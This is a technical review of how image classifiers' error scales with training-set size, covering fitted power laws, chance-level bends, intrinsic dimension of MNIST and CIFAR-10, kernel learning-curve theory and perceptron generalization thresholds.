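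The floor is the least certain part of the fit. Hoiem and colleagues drew four new error measurements from the estimated spread of their results on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, refitted the curve, and repeated this 100 times. The error at the largest size hardly changed between fits, but the floor varied widely. One CIFAR-100 fit, for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, has a floor of −2.2%, which is impossible. Hoiem and colleagues therefore compare networks by the error at a fixed size N and by a "data-reliance" figure, 2·γ·b·N^(−γ), which approximates the points lost by training on a quarter of the data. For the ResNet-18 above, this figure is 18 points at 40,000 images, while the fitted curve gives a loss of 17.

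### How chance level bends the curve

A classifier that has learned nothing still guesses, so the error cannot rise above chance. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, added this limit to the power law. They start from an unbounded quantity

ẽ(n, m) = n^(−γ) + d·m^(−β) + c

where m is the number of weights in the network, d and β describe how error falls as the network grows, and c belongs to the floor. For a network of fixed size the middle term is constant, so it simply raises the floor. They then pass ẽ through a factor written with complex numbers, which in real numbers is

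e = e0·ẽ / √(ẽ² + η²)

Here e0 is the error rate from random guessing, 0.9 for ten balanced classes, and η sets where the curve bends. When ẽ is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays near e0. When ẽ is much smaller than η, the error is close to (e0/η)·ẽ, an ordinary power law. At ẽ = η, the error is e0/√2, or about 64% in a ten-class task.

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted this formula to nine image and language datasets. On CIFAR-10 they used eight network widths and subsets as small as a thirty-second of the training set, roughly 1,600 images, with the same training settings throughout. For combinations of data and network size left out of the fit, the predicted error was off by under 1% of the true error on average, with a spread under 5%. They describe the bending factor as a convenience and leave the true shape of the transition open. Their smallest CIFAR-10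 subset is also well above the size at which a good network's accuracy approaches chance.

The bend makes a large difference in the invented hard task. If p is the plain power law's error, the bent error is p/√(1 + (p/e0)²). With the bend, going from 1,000 images to 500 lowers accuracy by 11 points instead of 21, and the error at 100 images is 79% instead of an impossible 163%. The bend barely changes the easy task's curve above 100 images.

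With the floor set to zero, only b and γ are left to fit. The table shows how well this version fits the results of the two networks that Brigato and Iocchi trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation.

| Training images (per class) | CNN-hc, measured accuracy % | CNN-hc, formula (γ = 0.31) | ResNet-20, measured accuracy % | ResNet-20, formula (γ = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10) | 32.5 | 31.9 | 26.6 | 24.0 |
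| 200 (20) | 38.2 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 31.8 |
| 400 (40) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| 800 (80) | 52.6 | 53.3 | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| 1,600 (160) | 60.3 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| 3,200 (320) | 67.7 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| 6,400 (640) | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| 12,800 (1,280) | 77.2 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 83.8 |

With two constants, the formula reproduces all eight CNN-hc results to within a percentage point. This network's nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis is the middle of an S-shaped curve. The formula does not fit the ResNet-20. Its prediction at 800 images is 5 points too high, far more than the scatter between runs could explain, so the ResNet-20's accuracy falls more sharply below 1,600 images than one power law and a chance level can account for.

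The bent formula also limits how steep a smooth fall can be. With no floor, the curve for a ten-class task is steepest at 48% accuracy, where the slope is 24γ points per doubling and γ is the exponent. An exponent of 0.5 allows at most 12 points, which matches the largest gain per doubling in the DeepCore curve. The ResNet-20 gains 13.4 points between 800 and 1,600 images, which would need an exponent of at least 0.56. Both networks gain 24 to 26 points on SVHN between 100 and 200 images, which would need an exponent of about 1 or more, well above most measured values. This is only a rough limit because the bend was chosen for convenience, but by this measure the SVHN fall is the most suspicious in the tables.

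### What the axes do

On a linear horizontal axis from 0 to 50,000 images, everything below 1,000 images takes up 2% of the width. Any curve that follows 1/√n therefore looks nearly vertical at the left edge and nearly flat after that. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve steepens gradually towards the left until it flattens at chance level.

The S-shape and its apparent threshold can therefore be a product of the logarithmic axis. For exponents up to 0.5, the bent formula without a floor has no S-shape on a linear axis, because each extra image raises accuracy by less than the one before, from the start. The DeepCore curve also flattens this way. Its first 50 images raise accuracy from chance by about 0.22 points each. Between 50 and 250 images, each adds 0.05 points, and between 5,000 and 10,000, each adds 0.002. The curve is steep from 500 to 10,000 images only when gains are measured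 per doubling of the training set.

Hoiem and colleagues plot error against 1/√n instead. On that axis, a power law with γ = 0.5 is a straight line that meets the left edge at the error floor, but the largest training sets crowd together.

Whether the vertical axis shows accuracy or error matters just as much. The table converts the DeepCore curve to error and shows how much accuracy falls and error rises per halving of the training set, averaged between each row and the one above it.

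| Training images (per class) | Test error % | Points lost per halving | Error multiplied per halving by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5) | 79.0 | – | – |
| 250 (25) | 69.2 | 4.2 | 1.06 |
| 500 (50) | 63.3 | 5.9 | 1.09 |
| 2,500 (250) | 35.5 | 12.0 | 1.28 |
| 5,000 (500) | 24.3 | 11.2 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 (1,000) | 12.9 | 11.4 | 1.88 |
| 20,000 (2,000) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.63 |
| 50,000 (5,000) | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.56 |

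The accuracy curve seems to level off above 10,000 images, but halving the data there still multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1.6, a larger factor than anywhere below 5,000 images. When error and the number of images are both plotted on logarithmic axes, a power law with no floor is a straight line with slope −γ. On these axes, the DeepCore curve is flat at the left, where the network is close to guessing, then bends downward and is roughly straight from about 5,000 images, with no sign of a floor.

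On MNIST, the accuracy of Nielsen's convolutional network rises by less than 13 points between 100 and 50,000 training images, but its error falls from 13.5% to 0.9%, a factor of 15. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's error falls by a similar factor of 14 between 500 and 50,000 images, while its accuracy rises by 59 points. The MNIST improvement took a 500-fold increase in data and the CIFAR-10 improvement a 100-fold increase, but most of the contrast between the "flat" MNIST curve and the "steep" CIFAR-10 curve comes from their different starting errors.

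### Predicting from a handful of images

Someone with 250 labelled images may want to know how accurate the classifier would be with 50,000. The bend near chance level makes this hard. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, found that a power law fitted to a few images per class can go badly wrong, because the error falls slowly at first and a fit to the slow part carries that slowness forward. Their piecewise power law uses a curve for small n and a straight line for large n, both on logarithmic axes:

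log e = θ1 + θ2·log n + θ3·(log n)²  for n ≤ N

log e = θ4 + θ5·log n  for n > N

The two pieces must meet at the switching point N with the same slope, which fixes θ4 and θ5 and leaves four numbers to find. N is the hardest to estimate because it may lie beyond the available data. Jain and colleagues estimate it with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained on learning curves from other datasets.

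The ordinary and piecewise power laws were compared on 16 image-classification datasets, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the curves were fitted to results at 50 to 250 images (5 to 25 per class) and used to predict accuracy at 5,000 to 50,000. Across the 16 datasets, the average error was 9.2 points with the ordinary power law and 5.8 with the piecewise one, 37% less. The piecewise version was better on 12 of the 16. With the best possible choice of N, its average error would have been 3.8 points.

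They also inverted the curves to estimate how many images a target accuracy requires. In one example, the ordinary power law gave an estimate 12 times too high. The piecewise law reduced that to 1.9 times, and limiting each round of data collection to the range where the prediction was reasonably certain reduced it to 1.2. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary law overestimated the requirement more than a thousandfold. On the classification datasets where its error was not so extreme, the full method reduced the overestimate by 76% on average.

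On CIFAR-10, the piecewise law cut the prediction error from 6.7 points to 0.9, but removing the floor from the plain power law also cut it to 0.9, so the curved piece explains less of the gain than it seems to. Five measurements close to chance level barely constrain the floor, and a wrong floor makes every prediction at large n inaccurate. The curved piece does matter on other datasets. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the error was 16.1 points without a floor and 4.1 with the piecewise law.

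The same method worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with the curves fitted at 1,000 to 5,000 images and tested at 10,000 and above. The ordinary power law was off by only 0.9 points, and the piecewise one by 0.3. Jain and colleagues compare this with an earlier group's power law for CIFAR-10, which was off by 39 points. They caution that the two studies used different subsets and training recipes, so the gap reflects the measurements as much as the formula.

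### Tests from 2025 and 2026

D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, measured exponents for three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 5 to 30 repetitions. One of the networks was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
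|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| ResNet | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Every network has its highest exponent on MNIST, the task whose accuracy curve looks flattest. A high exponent means that error shrinks by a large proportion as training images are added, but it is a poor guide to how many accuracy points a network loses when the training set is halved. The ResNet's exponent on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the simple network's. This conflicts with Hestness and colleagues, who found that changing the architecture shifts a curve without altering its exponent. The results may differ because Hestness and colleagues tuned the model size separately for each amount of data, while D'Amico and colleagues kept each network fixed.

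D'Amico and colleagues also derive the three regions from the training process. They track a measure of the size of the network's weights, which grows during training. Early on, error falls as a power of this measure, whatever the amount of data. The weight size at which error is lowest itself grows as a power of n, plus a constant. Combining the two gives

e(n) = k1·(k2·n^(γ2) + q2)^(−γ1) + q1

At small n, the constant q2 dominates and the error stays near chance. At large n, the error approaches the floor q1. In between, it follows a power law with exponent γ1·γ2. This product matched the directly measured exponent within fitting error in all nine cases. However, the CIFAR measurements begin at 4,000 or 6,000 images, so they cover the straight part of the curve and don't directly measure the steep falls at smaller n.

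The main weakness of such fits is still that they use few measurements. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), which varies network width on CIFAR-100, has 8 and 10 points per curve, too few to tell a power law from several other smooth functions. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports 11,536 training runs and 1,648 fits of a three-constant power law. All the fits converged, but each used only seven points, and a fit can converge even when the curve has the wrong form.

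Extrapolation has similar limits. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to small models held for models about ten times larger. For still larger models, independent estimates of the same law diverged because their floors differed widely, even though each estimate used 128 runs. Those experiments varied model size rather than the number of images, but the unstable floors in Hoiem and colleagues' work suggest that extrapolating to more images has the same problem.

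All these formulas assume that more data never hurts, so none of them can produce a curve whose error rises as the training set grows. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves for standard classification tasks, calls a curve well-behaved if its error always falls and each extra example helps less than the last. An earlier version of the database concluded that the great majority of curves are largely well-behaved. With newer data and stricter statistical tests, *LCDB 1.1* found more curves that break these rules, though rescaling the input features removed some of the violations.

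## Why CIFAR-10 needs more images than MNIST

A fitted power law shows how fast error falls with training-set size n, but it doesn't explain why the constants for photographs differ so much from those for digits. That depends in large part on how many independent ways the images vary and how the differences between classes are spread over that variation.

### The distance to the closest training image

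The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training image, so it fails when that image is too different to be a reliable guide. Ho (2022), in *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, uses the rule's error rate as a measure of how hard a task is, because in earlier work the error rate predicted classifier accuracy better than the other measures tested.

As training images are added, the distance from a new image to the closest training image shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. If n points evenly fill a line of length 1, neighbours are about 1/n apart. In a square with sides of length 1, they are about 1/√n apart, and in a d-dimensional cube, about n^(−1/d). Halving the spacing therefore takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many in a square and 2^d times as many in d dimensions.

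Each pixel value counts as a dimension, but real images occupy only a tiny part of the resulting space. Random pixel values almost never look like a digit. The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways real images differ. Handwritten digits vary in slant, stroke thickness and loop size, among other things. Photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, lighting, camera angle and background.

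Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in random subsets of n images. The distance shrank as n^(−1/d), with d about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. At those rates, halving the distance would take about 33,000 times as many images on MNIST and 34 billion times as many on CIFAR-10. Cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 50 would increase the distance by a factor of only 1.6 on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

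Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 59 points between 500 and 50,000 training images, although, judging by raw pixel distance, the extra images should barely help. Pixel distance therefore explains only part of why CIFAR-10 needs more images than MNIST.

### Measured intrinsic dimensions

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension from the neighbours of each image. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius grows as the radius to the power d, so in high dimensions most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. If T_j(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

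d = 1 / average of log(T_k(x) / T_j(x))

where the average runs over all images x and over the k − 1 neighbours closer than the k-th. If those neighbours are typically about 10% closer than the k-th, the average logarithm is about 0.1 and the estimated dimension is 10.

| Image set | Values per image | Dimension (k = 3) | Dimension (k = 5) | Dimension (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
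| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 |

CIFAR-10 has about twice the intrinsic dimension of MNIST whichever k is used, and SVHN lies between them. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10 but is much harder to classify, because it has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each.

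Pope and colleagues tested whether a task needs more training images when the images have more dimensions. They generated pictures with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and limited the dimension by holding some of the numbers at zero. If only 16 are free to vary, the pictures have at most 16 dimensions. They generated pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the breeds apart. The more free numbers there were, the more training images the network needed to reach a given test error. With 128 free numbers, increasing the size of the pictures from 16 pixels a side to 256 had little or no effect on the number of training images needed. CIFAR-10's larger number of pixel values is therefore probably not why it is harder than MNIST.

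In an experiment on real images, the same network was trained on five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all resized to 32×32 pixels. Datasets with higher dimension generally needed more images. However, some learning curves crossed when there were few training images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their dimensions would suggest. In another experiment, random noise with 256 to 2,560 independent directions was added to CIFAR-10. The estimated dimension (k = 3) rose from about 20 to 136, and the number of images needed rose in largely the same order. The noise also hides the objects in the images, so higher dimension may not be the only reason more images were needed.

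The dimension estimates are unreliable. When Pope and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 BigGAN images generated from 64 free numbers and then from 128, it estimated about 20 dimensions for both with k = 3 and about 32 for both with k = 20, so it easily underestimates high dimensions. Other methods disagree about which dataset has the higher dimension. One based on each image's two nearest neighbours gives 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, while another gives 25 and 96. Pope and colleagues rejected both methods because they badly overestimated the dimension of images generated from 10 free numbers.

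### How a kernel method learns a task piece by piece

Dimension describes the images but not their labels. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) uses both the images and the labels in an approximate formula for the average error at each training-set size. The formula applies to kernel regression, which predicts a number for each image from its similarity to the training images. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers. For classification, the correct number might be 1 for cats and 0 for everything else.

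The first step is to split the kernel, the method's fixed similarity function, into components. Each component φ_i is a fixed function that gives every image a number, and it has a weight λ_i that measures how much it contributes to the similarity:

K(x, x′) = λ₁·φ₁(x)·φ₁(x′) + λ₂·φ₂(x)·φ₂(x′) + …

For common kernels, the components with large weights vary smoothly from one image to the next, and those with small weights vary quickly. The second step is to write the correct answers, the target, as a sum of the same components. The squared error before training then splits into pieces E_i(0), one for each component. After training on n images, the remaining error in component i is

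E_i(n) = E_i(0) · (κ / (κ + n·λ_i))² / (1 − A)

where κ and A come from

κ = r + Σ_j κ·λ_j / (κ + n·λ_j)

A = n · Σ_j λ_j² / (κ + n·λ_j)²

Here r is the strength of a penalty on complicated solutions. The first equation has κ on both sides, so a computer usually solves it numerically. If n·λ_i is much smaller than κ, the fraction is close to 1 and the component is still unlearned. If n·λ_i is much larger than κ, the fraction is close to 0 and the component is nearly learned. A component with a small weight therefore needs more images to be learned. Dividing by 1 − A raises the error because the components not yet learned act as noise in the fit.

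Suppose a kernel has 10 coarse components with weight 0.1 each and 1,000 fine components with weight 0.001 each, and there is no penalty (r = 0). With 100 training images, κ is exactly 1. For a coarse component, n·λ is 10, so the squared fraction is (1/11)², or 0.0083. For a fine one, n·λ is 0.1, so the squared fraction is (1/1.1)², or 0.83. A is 0.165, and dividing both squared fractions by 1 − A, or 0.835, leaves 1% of the coarse error and 99% of the fine error.

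The table compares two hypothetical tasks with the same kernel, and gives the squared error as a percentage of its value before training. In the easy task, 90% of the initial error is in the coarse components. In the hard task, only 40% is.

| Training images | Coarse components | Fine components | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 116 | 52 | 88 |
| 50 | 4 | 110 | 15 | 68 |
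| 100 | 1 | 99 | 11 | 60 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 52 | 5 | 31 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The easy task reaches 15% error with 50 images, and the hard one needs about 760. Both use the same images and kernel, so the 15-fold difference comes entirely from where the target lies among the components. The fine error rises above 100% at first, when the kernel fits a few images exactly and gets the fine detail wrong everywhere else. The error collapses near 1,000 images only because the invented example has 1,010 components, so 1,010 images are enough to determine all of them. Real kernels have infinitely many components, which get smaller and smaller.

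The number of components at each level of detail grows quickly with the dimension d. In a Gaussian kernel, similarity fades with the squared distance between images. For this kernel and inputs drawn from a d-dimensional bell curve, there are d components at the first level, d(d + 1)/2 at the second and d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 at the third. Bordelon and colleagues simulated this for d = 20 and saw the error drop when n reached about 20 and again at about 210, although a stronger penalty smoothed the drops away. With d = 15, the second and third levels have 120 and 680 components, and with d = 35 they have 630 and 7,770. Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 follows a bell curve, but these counts suggest how a modest difference in dimension can lead to a tenfold difference in the data needed.

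Bordelon and colleagues also tested the formula on 8,000 random MNIST digits, using a kernel that describes an infinitely wide three-layer network. The formula matched the measured error of both the kernel and an ordinary neural network with wide layers. Because they computed the components and the target from all 8,000 labelled images, the match shows that the formula accounts for the curve, but not that someone with only 100 digits could have predicted it.

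### Exponents for MNIST and CIFAR-10

If the component weights and the target both decrease gradually, the steps merge into a power law. Spigler and colleagues measured its exponent for the Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, in which similarity falls with distance rather than squared distance. They reduced each task to two classes, odd against even digits on MNIST and two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. They averaged 400 runs at each size and fitted the exponent over the largest tenfold range of n.

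| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension d | 15 | 35 |
| Guaranteed exponent, 1/d | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Fitted exponent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Exponent calculated from the components | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Increase in n that halves the error, at the fitted exponent | 5.7-fold | 1,000-fold |

The fitted exponents were about the same for both kernels, and for both classification error and squared error. They are larger than 1/d, the best guarantee possible when the only assumption is a limit on how fast the target changes from one image to the next, and smaller than the 0.5 guaranteed under much stronger smoothness assumptions.

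Spigler and colleagues explained the intermediate values with a model in which the target is a random smooth function. When the kernel is not the limiting factor, the model's exponent is 2s/d, where s is roughly the number of times the target can be differentiated. If d is the effective dimension, the exponents of 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 give an s of 3 for MNIST and a little under 2 for CIFAR-10. Using the number of pixel values for d would instead require an s of about 150 for both datasets, which is hard to believe. CIFAR-10 is the harder task because its photographs vary in more ways and their labels change less smoothly.

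They calculated the exponents in the fourth row directly from the components. Roughly, n images let a kernel learn the first n components of the target, and the remaining error comes from the later components. If the target's squared size in component i falls as i^(−a), the error falls as n^(−(a − 1)). The measured a was 1.36 for MNIST and 1.07 for CIFAR-10. When a is close to 1, the target has almost as much in its later components as in its early ones, so the kernel learns only a little more of it from each new batch of images.

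These exponents explain a slow decline in error, but not a steep one. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the training set multiplies the error by only 1.07. A kernel method's error on CIFAR-10 is high and hardly changes with the number of training images, whereas a good network's error drops quickly once it has a few thousand images.

### Class information in the leading components

*Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (Roberts, John and colleagues, 2026) compares the two image sets by their principal components, the patterns of pixel variation that account for most of the differences between images. The first 16 components carry 75.4% of the information that separates the classes on MNIST but only 37.7% on CIFAR-10, where components as far down as the 70th help to separate the classes. Roberts and colleagues do not explain how they computed these shares,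 so the contrast between them is more informative than either number.

They attribute the contrast to alignment. MNIST digits are centred and have a standard size, so a given pixel has a similar meaning in every image. For example, a bright pixel in the middle is evidence against a zero. In CIFAR-10 the position, angle and scale of the animal or vehicle vary, so the leading components mostly describe position and pose, and information about the class appears in later components.

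Their classification results fit this account. They compared two vision transformers with nearly the same number of weights, one that takes in patches of the image and one that takes in only the 16 components.

| MNIST training images (per class) | Patches, accuracy % | 16 components, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5) | 29.6 | 60.8 |
| 200 (20) | 43.5 | 77.3 |
| 1,000 (100) | 76.6 | 87.3 |
| 5,000 (500) | 94.3 | 91.8 |

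On MNIST, the 16 components raise accuracy by about 30 points at the two smallest training sizes. With 5,000 images, they lower accuracy because they leave out detail that the patch network can use with that much data. The best number of components also grows with the data, from 16 at 50 images to 32 at 200, as the kernel theory suggests. The gains from adding components are small, though, and 32 and 64 components perform almost equally well at 1,000 and 5,000 images.

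The same 16 components gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 at any size. Roberts and colleagues report these results as AUC, the chance that the classifier scores an image of a class above one from another class, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. With 50 images, the two networks performed about the same (0.640 with patches and 0.632 with components). With 1,000 images, the patch network did better, scoring 0.764 against 0.718. Using 64 or 128 components changed little. The missing class information is spread thinly over many components, and a small training set is too noisy to show which ones matter.

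### Redundant images and near-duplicates

A training image is redundant if the network can learn the same thing from the other images. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing random images from a large training set lowers accuracy slightly. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing a tenth of the images raises the error from 4.4% to 4.8%, or about one extra mistake for every eleven it already made.

Ho trained LeNet-5 on every sixth MNIST image, 10,000 in all, and again on all 60,000. After 15 epochs both networks had an error of 0.3% on their own training images, but test error was 2.6% with the smaller set and 1.2% with the full one. The additional 50,000 images therefore raised test accuracy by 1.4 points and more than halved the number of mistakes. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of using fewer images, because the two groups of writers alternate over most of the MNIST training file.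 Taking every sixth image probably selects from only one group, while the test set includes both.

Redundancy also depends on how it is measured. By pixel distance, CIFAR-10 photographs are more redundant than MNIST digits, since removing half of the training images moves the closest one only 2% further away on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% on MNIST. Yet extra images improve accuracy more on CIFAR-10. A new photograph of a dog is rarely close in pixels to any earlier one, so it helps by adding evidence about what dogs have in common, which a classifier has to be able to extract.

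Near-duplicates between CIFAR-10's training and test sets inflate the measured accuracy, but only slightly for a good network. If the 330 or so duplicated test images were otherwise as hard as the rest, a network with 4.4% error would get about 15 of them wrong without the copies in the training set, so the copies can add at most about 0.15 points to its accuracy. A weak classifier that memorises its training images and has 50% error could gain about 1.6 points.

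Near-duplicates have even less effect where CIFAR-10's curve is steep. With 5,000 training images, only about 33 test images have their copy in the subset, and a network with 24% error would get about eight of those wrong without the copies. The copies therefore lower the error by about 0.08 points, while halving the training set at that size raises it by about 11, so near-duplicates cannot explain the steepness. Any near-duplicates within the training set would, however, lower the estimates of intrinsic dimension, because a neighbour at almost zero distance makes log(T_k/T_j) very large.

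### Where kernel theory stops applying

The kernel formula assumes that the components and their weights stay the same throughout training. This is true of a kernel method by definition, and nearly true of an extremely wide network with suitable starting weights. An ordinary convolutional network changes its features as it trains, so it can give more weight to whatever separates cats from trucks, making the components that matter for the task easier to learn.

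Spigler and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.1 for kernels on CIFAR-10, while D'Amico and colleagues measured 0.25 for a simple convolutional network and 0.56 for a ResNet. The gap between kernels and networks is smaller on MNIST, with 0.4 for kernels and 0.55 and 0.69 for the two networks. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the kernel tasks had two classes and the network tasks had ten. Still, learned features appear to help more on CIFAR-10's photographs than on MNIST's digits.

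The DeepCore curve for CIFAR-10 suggests that this advantage depends on having enough images. Below 500 images, each halving multiplies the ResNet-18's error by 1.06 to 1.09, close to the 1.07 for a kernel with an exponent of 0.1. Above 10,000 images, the factor is about 1.6. The network may at first have too few images to learn useful features, so that it improves no faster than a kernel, and begin to learn them in the steep region. The bend near chance level would also flatten the start of the curve, and these measurements cannot separate the two causes.

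Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, also used nearest neighbours but measured distance in a trained network's features instead of in pixels. They assumed that the chance of misclassifying a test image is its distance to the closest training image divided by a constant δ, capped at 1. The average error then falls as 1/(δ·n^(1/d)), where n is the number of training images and d is the dimension of the network's features. To find d, they inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a trained network, retrained it briefly, and looked for the smallest width that did not reduce accuracy. They found that d was 2 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 or 3 for CIFAR-100, and 3 or 4 for ImageNet.

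A trained network has therefore removed almost all the variation that makes photographs hard to classify in pixel space. With d = 2, the error falls as 1/√n on both tasks, and the difference between them comes from δ. On MNIST, with LeNet, δ is about as large as the typical spread of the features, so a digit can be far from any training digit and still have a fair chance of a correct label. On CIFAR-10, δ is only about a seventh of the spread for a ResNet-18 and a tenth for the 16-layer VGG16. In the model, the number of images needed for a given error is proportional to the squared ratio of spread to δ, so CIFAR-10 would need about 45 times as many images as MNIST with the ResNet-18 and about 110 times as many with the VGG16.

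These figures depend on a fitted value of δ. Bisla and colleagues took the features from a network trained on half the data and chose δ to match the error measured on smaller subsets. The resulting curves match the measured ones well at large n but poorly at small n, where the networks overfit.

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) also extended the exact theory, giving a formula that applies to any fixed set of features, including those taken from an already trained network. The formula reproduces measured learning curves on realistic data. Theory can therefore handle the learning problem that remains once good features are given, but it does not yet explain how the features themselves depend on n.

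In Ho's LeNet-5 experiment, training on fewer images left the network with worse features for comparing images, as well as fewer examples to compare against. Ho measured the nearest-neighbour error on the MNIST test images after each layer. The error generally fell from layer to layer, with most of the improvement from training in the last few layers. It ended below 1.5% in the network trained on 60,000 images but stayed above 2% in the one trained on 10,000. In the smaller-data network, further epochs separated the training digits more cleanly but hardly improved the separation of the test digits.

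## Whether there are true thresholds in the number of images

The learning curves of kernel methods are mostly smooth, but some learners have a true threshold in the number of training examples. Mathematicians have proved this for one very simple network, and physicists have found similar behaviour in artificial tasks that resemble image classification more closely. These cases show what causes a jump, and so what to look for in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 curves.

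### A network that jumps to zero error

The perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. In the case with a proven threshold, every weight is +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same design searches for weights that reproduce all the labels. The student's error is the share of new inputs on which its label differs from the teacher's.

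The result depends on the number of training examples per weight, n/N. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many sets of weights fit the examples when this ratio is below about 1.245, and only the teacher's weights fit them when it is above. For large N, the student's error therefore drops to zero abruptly at this ratio. A perceptron with one weight per MNIST pixel (N = 784) would reach this point at about 980 examples if the inputs were random patterns instead of digits.

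Györgyi and other physicists calculated this transition around 1990 with non-rigorous methods. The first proofs gave only upper limits on where it happens. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough, and Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered this to 1.448. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the physicists' formula in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They evaluated it numerically at about 1.249, compared with the older figure of 1.245.

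### What causes the jump

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, explain the jump as a competition between the number of wrong candidates and the rate at which examples eliminate them. Take all the students that have a share p of their weights wrong. Their number grows with N roughly as e^(N·H(p)), where

H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

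Each of them has the same error on new inputs, which depends on the angle between its weights and the teacher's:

ε(p) = arccos(1 − 2p) / π

A student with error ε labels n random examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying this by the number of candidates gives the average number that survive:

e^(N·[H(p) + (n/N)·ln(1 − ε)])

The average heads towards zero when n/N exceeds H(p) / (−ln(1 − ε)). The table gives this ratio for several values of p.

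| Weights wrong, % | Error on new inputs, % | Examples per weight that eliminate the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 1.28 |
| 15 | 25.3 | 1.45 |
| 25 | 33.3 | 1.39 |
| 40 | 43.6 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 1.00 |

Candidates with about 15% of their weights wrong take the most examples to eliminate. A candidate with only 1% wrong is harder to rule out individually, because it answers 94% of new inputs correctly, but there are so few of these that 0.85 examples per weight eliminate them all. By the time the 15% group is gone, every group closer to the teacher is already gone, so the limit on the student's error falls from about 25% straight to zero.

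This calculation puts the jump at 1.448, but the true value is about 1.25. The estimate is too high because it averages the number of surviving students over training sets. Similar students tend to survive or fail together, so a few unlucky training sets leave a huge number of survivors and raise the average, even when a typical training set leaves none.

When weights can take any value, a student can be arbitrarily close to the teacher, so candidates remain at every small error. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) found that error then falls in proportion to 1/n, as long as the training error varies smoothly with the weights. In one of Barbier and colleagues' examples with continuous weights, the best possible error also falls smoothly. Image classifiers have continuous weights, but this doesn't rule out a jump. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*,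 Schwarze and Hertz (1993) calculated a sudden drop in error for networks with many hidden units, whether the weights were binary or continuous.

The rule being learned also matters, even when the learner and the inputs stay the same. Haussler and colleagues considered a learner that can represent any rule of the form "inputs 3, 7 and 12 are all on". If the true rule is "always yes", each random example rules out about half of the inputs that could still be part of the rule. With 1,000 inputs, about ten examples are enough, and the worst error among the surviving rules drops suddenly from nearly 100% to zero. If the true rule is "always no", the limit on the error falls gradually, roughly as a power law.

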